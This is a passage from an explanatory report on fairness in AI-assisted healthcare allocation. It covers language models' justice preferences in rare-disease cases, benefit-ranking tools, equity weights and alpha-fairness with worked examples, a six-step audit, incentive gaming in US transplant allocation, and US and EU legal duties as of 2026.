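This shows that developers can change a model's priorities fairly easily, but matching survey answers is itself a proxy for allocating kidneys well. Participants favoured lighter drinkers and patients with dependents, and a transplant service might have good reasons to ignore both factors. The new priorities would also be stored in the model's parameters, so a patient who lost out couldn't read them.

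### Equal shares and rare diseases

*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, on 208 short cases about patients with rare diseases. Each case offered two medically defensible options that served different values: respecting the patient's wishes, doing good, avoiding harm, or justice. GPT-4.1 drafted the cases from databases of real diseases, and other AI systems and six people with medical or biomedical backgrounds screened them. The tested models received the cases without the values attached to each option.

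All 11 models favoured justice over the other values, but this does not necessarily help the worst-off patients. Justice in the study could mean giving priority to the greatest need, correcting a disadvantage, sharing resources equally or producing the largest total benefit. The models overwhelmingly favoured equal shares over need, and responded little to differences in how ill patients were.

Dividing care equally can leave someone with a rare and severe disease with too little. In a hypothetical clinic, 20 patients share 60 hours of a specialist's time. Nineteen have common conditions and need two hours each, while one has a rare disease that takes 20 hours to diagnose. The total need is 58 hours, so the clinic has enough time for everyone. Equal shares give each patient three hours, so 19 patients get an hour more than they need and the patient with the rare disease goes undiagnosed.

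With only 40 hours, the choice is harder. Equal shares would fully serve the 19 patients with common conditions, but diagnosing the rare disease would leave nine of them with nothing. Someone who wanted to help the most people would choose equal shares too. Some treatments can't be shared at all. Zhao and colleagues mention gene therapies that cost more than $2 million a dose. An equal share of a hospital's budget would buy each patient only a useless fraction of a dose.

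The models' choices also varied with who was making the decision. They favoured justice when a committee decided, doing good when clinicians decided, and the patient's wishes when the patient decided. A hospital might therefore get different advice about the same patient depending on how it described the model's role. But the researchers identified the decision-maker from the text of each case, and committees may handle more cases about scarce resources. About 60% of the cases with an identifiable decision-maker involved a committee, so a different mix of cases might have weakened the overall preference for justice.

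The preference for equal shares has a similar limitation. The researchers built each case around a conflict between two values, such as justice and the patient's wishes, not between two meanings of justice. How often the models chose equal shares may therefore depend partly on how often the cases offered that option and what the alternative was. A direct test would describe one scarce treatment and two patients, then describe one patient as steadily sicker to see when the model changed its answer.

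### Race, income and insurance

Neither experiment shows whether models treat patients differently because of race, income or insurance. The kidney scenarios varied age, drinking, dependents and health, and the rare-disease analysis covered the decision-maker, the patient's age, and whether patients decided for themselves. But Dickerson and colleagues cite earlier research in which details such as socioeconomic status changed models' moral judgments, which is a good reason to check whether such details also change the drugs a model recommends.

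A simple test is to give a model the same case twice and change only one detail, such as the patient's insurance. A different answer would show that the detail affects the model's recommendation, but wouldn't always be a mistake. If the model recommends a cheaper drug to an uninsured patient, that patient may be more likely to take it. The patient would be worse off, though, if the model stopped recommending a necessary scan. A change caused by race alone would be much harder to defend.

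The test also misses indirect effects, such as the effect of past bills on the care management score. A model might respond to a patient's address or way of writing even when nobody mentions income. In Utah, Doctronic has to log every decision point. If the state also knew where patients lived, it could use those logs to compare how often the chatbot refers patients from richer and poorer areas who take the same drug.

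### From short cases to real patients

A written case differs from a real request in ways that could change a model's answer. The researchers supply all the facts in a few sentences, whereas Doctronic must get them from a patient who may forget or misunderstand something. In the rare-disease study, models also had to choose one of two options, while Doctronic can refer a difficult case to a doctor. Doctronic's list of drugs rules out many dangerous choices before the conversation starts. Dickerson and colleagues say they aimed to study value judgments, not to evaluate real allocation policies, and they cite evidence that small changes in wording can substantially alter a model's answers.

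Before the pilot, Doctronic's scientists compared its system with doctors on 500 urgent-care video visits. The leading diagnosis matched in 81% of cases and the treatment plan in 99.2%. These results may reveal little about renewals, because an urgent-care visit usually concerns a new problem, while a renewal depends on whether a long-term drug is still suitable. The study couldn't have predicted how often the chatbot would refer renewals needlessly. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch.

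Short cases can still reveal tendencies that deserve a closer look. For example, a hospital that wanted a model to sort referrals to a genetics clinic would have reason to worry that the model might overlook severity. Before using the model to schedule appointments, the hospital could run it on last year's referrals and check where it placed the sickest patients.

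## How allocation objectives are written and audited

A hospital can do a small audit by running a language model on last year's referrals. It can judge the result only if someone has already decided which patients should come first, and the objective should state that decision.

### Ranking by expected benefit

Zaccagnino and colleagues, whose planning tool for Italian health services looks for the largest total benefit, rank pairs instead of patients. Each pair joins a patient to one service, such as remote monitoring or a case manager. For each pair, the tool estimates

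E[outcome with the service − outcome with current care]

for people with similar records. A risk score covers only the second term. It gives a patient the same place in the queue for every service, although monitoring might help her a great deal and a case manager hardly at all.

In the main simulation, the outcome is the number of days in a year that a patient spends alive and out of hospital. The researchers left out palliative care because services can share one ranking only if they aim at the same outcome. Good palliative care may not add any days out of hospital, so a ranking by this measure could have put it last.

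The tool predicts both outcomes from other people's records and then corrects the predictions. Suppose it predicts 340 days with monitoring and 330 without, for a patient who had a 25% chance of getting monitoring. She got it and had 342 days. The tool divides the extra 2 days by 0.25, because she also has to represent the three in four similar patients who went without, and adds the result to the predicted gain:

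(340 − 330) + (342 − 340)/0.25 = 18 days.

A single estimate like this is very noisy, so the researchers train the ranking only on comparisons where the estimates differ by clearly more than the noise.

In the main simulation, the tool achieved 94% of the benefit of a perfect allocation with the same resources. The researchers then simulated treatments and outcomes using real records of adults in Benevento, in southern Italy, with room for only about 900 of some 22,000 eligible patients. The tool achieved 84% of the possible benefit when risk and benefit were partly correlated and 85% when they weren't. The second result is encouraging, because ranking by risk should do badly in that case. When more of the services were useless or harmful, the figure fell to 66%, and about 12% of the tool's choices did harm.

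The biggest danger is information that staff had but didn't record. Suppose monitoring saves every patient ten days in hospital a year, but nurses give it only to people who look frail. Frail patients would spend 40 days in hospital without monitoring and spend 30 with it, while sturdier patients spend 20 without it. If the records don't show frailty, monitored patients appear to do worse because they spend 30 days in hospital rather than 20, and the tool would learn to withhold a service that works.

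In a simulation with this kind of hidden information, the tool put two pairs in the right order only 57% of the time, compared with 81% in the standard scenario. Every pair still passed the checks for having enough data for an estimate. A hospital might not notice the problem from its own results either. Even in the main simulation, where the tool got the order right 80% of the time, the measure a hospital could calculate without knowing the truth was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

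The most reliable way to deal with hidden information is to offer a new service to randomly chosen eligible patients for a while, so that nobody's unrecorded judgement affects who gets it.

### Equity weights and priority to the worse off

Ranking by benefit counts everyone's gains equally. An *equity weight* changes this by multiplying the gains of a worse-off group. In the two-district example, with *a* courses going to A and a weight of *w* on deaths averted in B, the ministry would maximise

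0.045*a* + *w* × 0.040(100 − *a*).

This is still a straight line, so the best allocation is still all or nothing, and it switches from A to B at a weight of 1.125. Every death averted in B has the same weight, so a split never scores higher than giving everything to A or everything to B.

Health economists have a fuller method called *distributional cost-effectiveness analysis*. The analyst estimates each group's current health and how much it would gain from a programme, allowing for who gets the treatment and who completes it. The analyst then subtracts the health each group loses when other services are cut to fund the programme. Suppose the ministry paid for the 100 courses by closing a clinic in B that prevents one death a year. Sending every course to A would then leave 5.5 deaths in A and 21 in B, and the programme would avert a net 3.5 deaths instead of 4.5.

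Finally, the analyst compares the resulting distributions under several levels of concern about inequality, to show the ministry at which level its choice would change. The weakest step is usually subtracting the losses, because few health services know which patients lose out when they cut a budget.

People who want every gain to count equally can ask which rule someone would choose before knowing which district she would live in. If she were equally likely to be a patient in either, sending all the courses to A would give her the best chance of survival. Equity weights also give every patient group a reason to claim that it is the worst off. And a government may have better ways to deal with poverty, such as paying for transport, than its rules for sharing out drugs.

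The case for giving priority to the worse off starts from the idea that the same gain matters more to people who have less. Patients in district B already face the higher risk of death, and a rule that sends the drug elsewhere because they can't afford to finish the course makes them suffer for their poverty twice. They also know they live in B, and a slightly higher average survival rate across both districts doesn't help them.

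The two sides disagree about whether the value of averting a death depends on how badly off the patient already was. A ministry can give priority to the worse off without minimising the gap between districts. If it minimised the gap, it could improve its score by letting more people die in district A, which hardly anyone wants.

### Alpha-fairness in the two districts

A weight that shrinks as a group gains more would avoid some of the all-or-nothing answers. *Alpha-fairness* is a formula that does this with a single number, α. If *u* is the amount of some good that a person or group has, the planner maximises the sum over everyone of

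*u*^(1 − α) / (1 − α),

or the sum of ln *u* when α is 1. In effect, each extra unit gets a weight of 1/*u*^α. When α is 0, every unit counts the same. When α is 1, a unit counts half as much for a group that has twice as much, and when α is 2, a quarter as much. As α becomes very large, only the group with the least matters.

Suppose *u* is the number of deaths averted in each district, which is 0.045*a* in A and 0.040(100 − *a*) in B. For any α above 0, the best split is

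courses to A / courses to B = (0.045/0.040)^((1 − α)/α).

The ministry could instead define *u* as the survival rate in each district, which is 90 + 0.045*a* per cent in A and 84 − 0.040*a* per cent in B.

| α | Courses to A if *u* is deaths averted | Courses to A if *u* is the survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 53 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 49 | 0 |
| Very large | 47 | 0 |

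If the objective counts deaths averted, even the most extreme concern for equality only moves the split to about 47 courses for A and 53 for B. Each district then has about 2.1 fewer deaths, so B still has ten more deaths than A, as it would without the drug.

When the objective uses survival rates, a very large α gives every course to B, because B has the lower survival rate however the ministry divides the courses. The allocation also changes quickly, from every course going to A when α is below about 0.7 to every course going to B when α is above about 1.7.

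A ministry could therefore announce an α of 2 as a firm commitment to fairness and then either split the courses almost evenly or give A none, depending on whether it applies the formula to gains or to final health. That choice matters as much as the formula. How final health is expressed can matter too. Survival rates of 90% and 80% are fairly similar, but death rates of 10% and 20% differ by a factor of two, so a formula that works with ratios would favour B more strongly if it used death rates.

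Analysts can also convert an unequal result into the survival rate that would be just as good if both districts had it. With an α of 2, sending everything to B is equivalent to 86.9% survival in both districts, and sending everything to A is equivalent to 86.6%. Average survival is higher when everything goes to A (87.25%) than when it goes to B (87.0%), so the ministry can see that giving B priority lowers average survival by a quarter of a percentage point.

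### Training predictions for a fair allocation

An allocation like this still depends on predictions of who will benefit. *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (Wang and Chen, 2026) trains the prediction model and the allocation together. The method simultaneously reduces prediction errors, the difference in those errors between groups, and *regret*. Regret is how much worse the allocation scores on alpha-fairness because the planner used predictions instead of the true values. The team in Sierra Leone reweighted forecasting errors for a similar reason, but its objective was to reduce unmet demand.

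Wang and Chen tested the method on data from the care management study, with an α of 2. Lower numbers are better throughout the table.

| What training reduced | Regret, simple linear model | Regret, larger neural network | Difference in errors between Black and other patients, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction errors only | 0.193 | 0.139 | 21.2 |
| Regret only | 0.229 | 0.129 | 71.0 |
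| All three | 0.131 | 0.130 | 25.3 |

Joint training cut the simple model's regret by about a third. The larger network already predicted well, so joint training helped it much less, and the advantage disappeared when α was 0.5 or 1.5. Reducing regret alone also left much larger differences in accuracy between groups, which would matter if a hospital used the same predictions for anything else. So the method is most useful to a planner with a weak model and a strong preference for equality.

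The test is weaker evidence about real patients because Wang and Chen constructed each patient's "benefit" from avoidable spending and the number of chronic conditions, which is closer to need than to the effect of care. Their formula also applies to gains, not final health. With an α of 2 and equal costs, a patient who gains four times as much from each unit of care receives half as many units. If more chronic conditions mean a larger constructed benefit, as seems likely, the fair allocation gives sicker patients less care.

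### An audit in six steps

An audit checks how an objective affects patients, ideally before the system is used on any of them. The steps below require no advanced mathematics, but several require data that the system's owner may not have or may not want to share.

1. State the goal in a form that could turn out not to have been met. "Improve care" can hardly fail, while "reduce deaths without widening the gap between districts" can. The owners have to agree on one version, which may be difficult if they have several aims, as the UK liver scheme does. This step can't reveal a concern that nobody in the room thought to mention.

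2. Name the target variable, the period it covers and the people in the data. A label such as "risk" isn't enough, so the auditor needs the technical documents or the code. The auditor should also ask for the allocation rule, because a good prediction can still feed a bad cut-off or an unfair exemption.

3. Compare real need across groups at equal scores. This takes a measure of illness other than the target, along with data on race, income or whatever else defines the groups. It also takes a lot of patients. If the number of chronic conditions has a standard deviation of 2.5, an auditor needs about 100 people from each group with similar scores to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of one condition. For a group that makes up 15% of the patients in the top 3%, that means scoring about 22,000 people. The comparison can miss illnesses that no doctor recorded, and it doesn't show who would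 benefit from treatment.

4. Simulate who would be treated under rival objectives. Past records are enough for a first attempt, and at least one of the rivals should measure final health. The auditor should report results for each group as well as the gap between them, since Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, found that some fairness constraints leave certain subgroups significantly worse off. A single simulation can also look more certain than it is. When Zaccagnino and colleagues refitted their model to the same synthetic data, roughly a quarter of the top tenth of the ranking changed.

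5. Check for groups shut out. Averages can hide them, as with the stockout objective that the Sierra Leone team rejected because it could abandon a few large facilities. Zaccagnino and colleagues recommend comparing subgroups at every stage, including who is eligible, who has enough data for a recommendation and who has to wait. The auditor also needs a census or another outside source to find people who never received a score. Small groups are difficult to judge: if a system treats 5% of patients, a group of 60 has about a 5% chance of getting nothing through bad luck alone.

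6. Monitor outcomes and appeals. A system can first run silently, producing recommendations that staff inspect but don't act on. Once it is in use, the auditor needs to follow the patients it turned down as well as those it selected. Appeals are useful but misleading on their own. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 100 patients in a rich area and 100 in a poor one, and half of the first group appeal but only a tenth of the second. The records would show 50 appeals against 10, and the rich area would appear to have the bigger problem.

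The third and fourth steps exposed the flaw in the care management score, and a hospital could repeat them each year at little cost. The sixth step is slower and more expensive, but no earlier step can show whether treatment helped anyone.

### How doctors and hospitals respond to a rule

Simulations on past records assume that people will behave the same way after a rule changes. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence from American transplants that this assumption is risky.

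Since 2018, the US has sorted patients who need a heart transplant into six levels of urgency, partly according to the device that supports them. A balloon pump, which doctors place in the main artery to help a weak heart, puts a patient in the second-highest level, while a longer-lasting implanted pump puts a patient in the fourth. After the rule changed, the share of patients who were on a balloon pump until their transplant rose from 7.0% to 24.9%. Balloon pumps can cause bleeding and reduce the blood supply to other organs, so some patients may have taken on those risks for a better place in the queue.

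Part of the increase could have happened even if doctors used no more balloon pumps than before. If the figures count people who received a heart, and patients with pumps now get hearts sooner, those patients' share would rise. But an increase of more than threefold is large enough to justify looking at individual cases.

A doctor could also defend the practice. The levels measure urgency only roughly, and a doctor who sees that a patient is sicker than her level suggests might use a pump to correct the mistake. Anagnostides and colleagues acknowledge this argument. It is a good argument for an individual patient but a weaker one for the whole system, because upgrading patients doesn't create more hearts, and patients whose doctors are reluctant to upgrade them fall behind.

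The organisations that collect organs have responded to a different measure, the number of organs they waste, which regulators have watched more closely since 2021. An organisation may skip the official queue if an organ would otherwise spoil. The share of kidneys allocated out of sequence rose from 2% in 2020 to 18% in 2023. The number of discarded organs rose too, which casts doubt on the claim that skipping the queue prevented waste, though discards might have risen even more without it. After federal officials began to scrutinise the practice in 2025, the rate of such exceptions fell from 20% in 2024 to 9% by early 2026. This quick fall suggests that many had been avoidable.

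A public rating gives hospitals a reason to delay risky transplants until a new reporting period begins. The rating depends partly on how many transplanted organs still work after a year, and its reporting periods close in April and October. Anagnostides and colleagues found a small but statistically significant rise in transplants and accepted offers in May, which is consistent with such delays. This is the weakest of their examples, because they report no matching rise after the October deadline and say that ruling out other causes would take a more rigorous study.

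When a hospital removes a dying patient from the transplant waiting list, the death is left out of its waiting-list figures, whatever the reason for the removal. Between 2010 and 2024, about 20% of heart candidates left the list for reasons other than a transplant or death. Hospitals described more than a third of these patients as too sick and put nearly a third under "Other". An audit should therefore count deaths and removals together, as the UK's liver figures do.

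One remedy is to rely less on facts that a hospital can change, such as the choice of device. Another is to use a continuous score, so that a small change in treatment can't move a patient up a whole level. Anagnostides and colleagues also suggest checking cases at random and penalising hospitals that can't justify a device. The penalties might have to be severe. If an unjustified pump is worth $10,000 to a hospital, and auditors check 5% of cases and catch every abuse in those cases, the penalty has to exceed $200,000 to deter abuse. A penalty that large could discourage doctors from using pumps that patients need.

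People can also try to influence the objective before it is used. US officials set the weights in the lung allocation score partly by asking patients, surgeons, donor families and others to compare its components, and they are developing a similar score for hearts. Staff at a small rural hospital have a reason to favour sharing organs over longer distances, which staff at a large city hospital have a reason to oppose. Anagnostides and colleagues would rather ask people what the system should achieve and let a computer work out the weights. People could still answer strategically, but the questions would be easier. A health minister can probably say whether she cares more about equal gains or about survival in the worst-off district, but she may have no idea what α should be.

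### Legal duties in December 2026

In the US, the main rule on patient care decision support tools comes from the Affordable Care Act and applies to health programmes that receive federal money. The regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, includes a general ban on using these tools to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. Providers must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of these characteristics. They must then take steps to reduce the risk of discrimination, according to The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*.

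In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 regulation that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. The section on decision tools isn't among the cancelled provisions listed in *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) from the Department of Health and Human Services, which enforces the regulation. The department confirmed in June that the remaining provisions are still in force.

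The duty to look for risky tools depends on the tools' inputs, which makes it poorly suited to finding a problem like the one in care management. A hospital would have had to identify that score because it used age and sex, even though it did not use race. A version without age and sex could have treated Black patients just as badly, but this duty would not have covered it. The general ban would still apply, though someone would first have to discover the disparity.

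The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets stricter duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. They were due to start applying in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. There are now three main dates:

- December 2, 2027, for the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include judging who is eligible for public healthcare services and sorting emergency patients
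- August 2, 2028, for AI in certain regulated products, including medical devices that need an outside assessment
- August 2, 2030, for high-risk systems meant for public authorities that were already in use before the duties began

Other systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A private hospital could therefore buy a score in 2027 and use it for years without the duties applying.

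The duties for medical devices may also become lighter. The regulation lets the European Commission limit requirements where device law already gives equal protection. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) describes a separate Commission proposal, from December 2025, to make device law the main framework for these products.

Once the duties apply, developers of high-risk systems will have to look for biases that could harm people's health or lead to illegal discrimination. The 2026 regulation lets them use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, if other data wouldn't be enough. Hospitals and other users may do the same, which removes one obstacle to comparing need across groups, but the regulation states that they don't have to check for bias.

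Neither law requires anyone to simulate rival objectives, show that the selected patients benefit most, or give priority to the worse off. The US rule doesn't protect people on the basis of income or distance from a clinic. The EU's high-risk category for healthcare services covers decisions about individuals, so software that divides medicines among districts would probably fall outside it. A ministry that used accurate data to send all 100 courses to district A could probably comply with both laws, unless the districts also differed in race or another protected characteristic.
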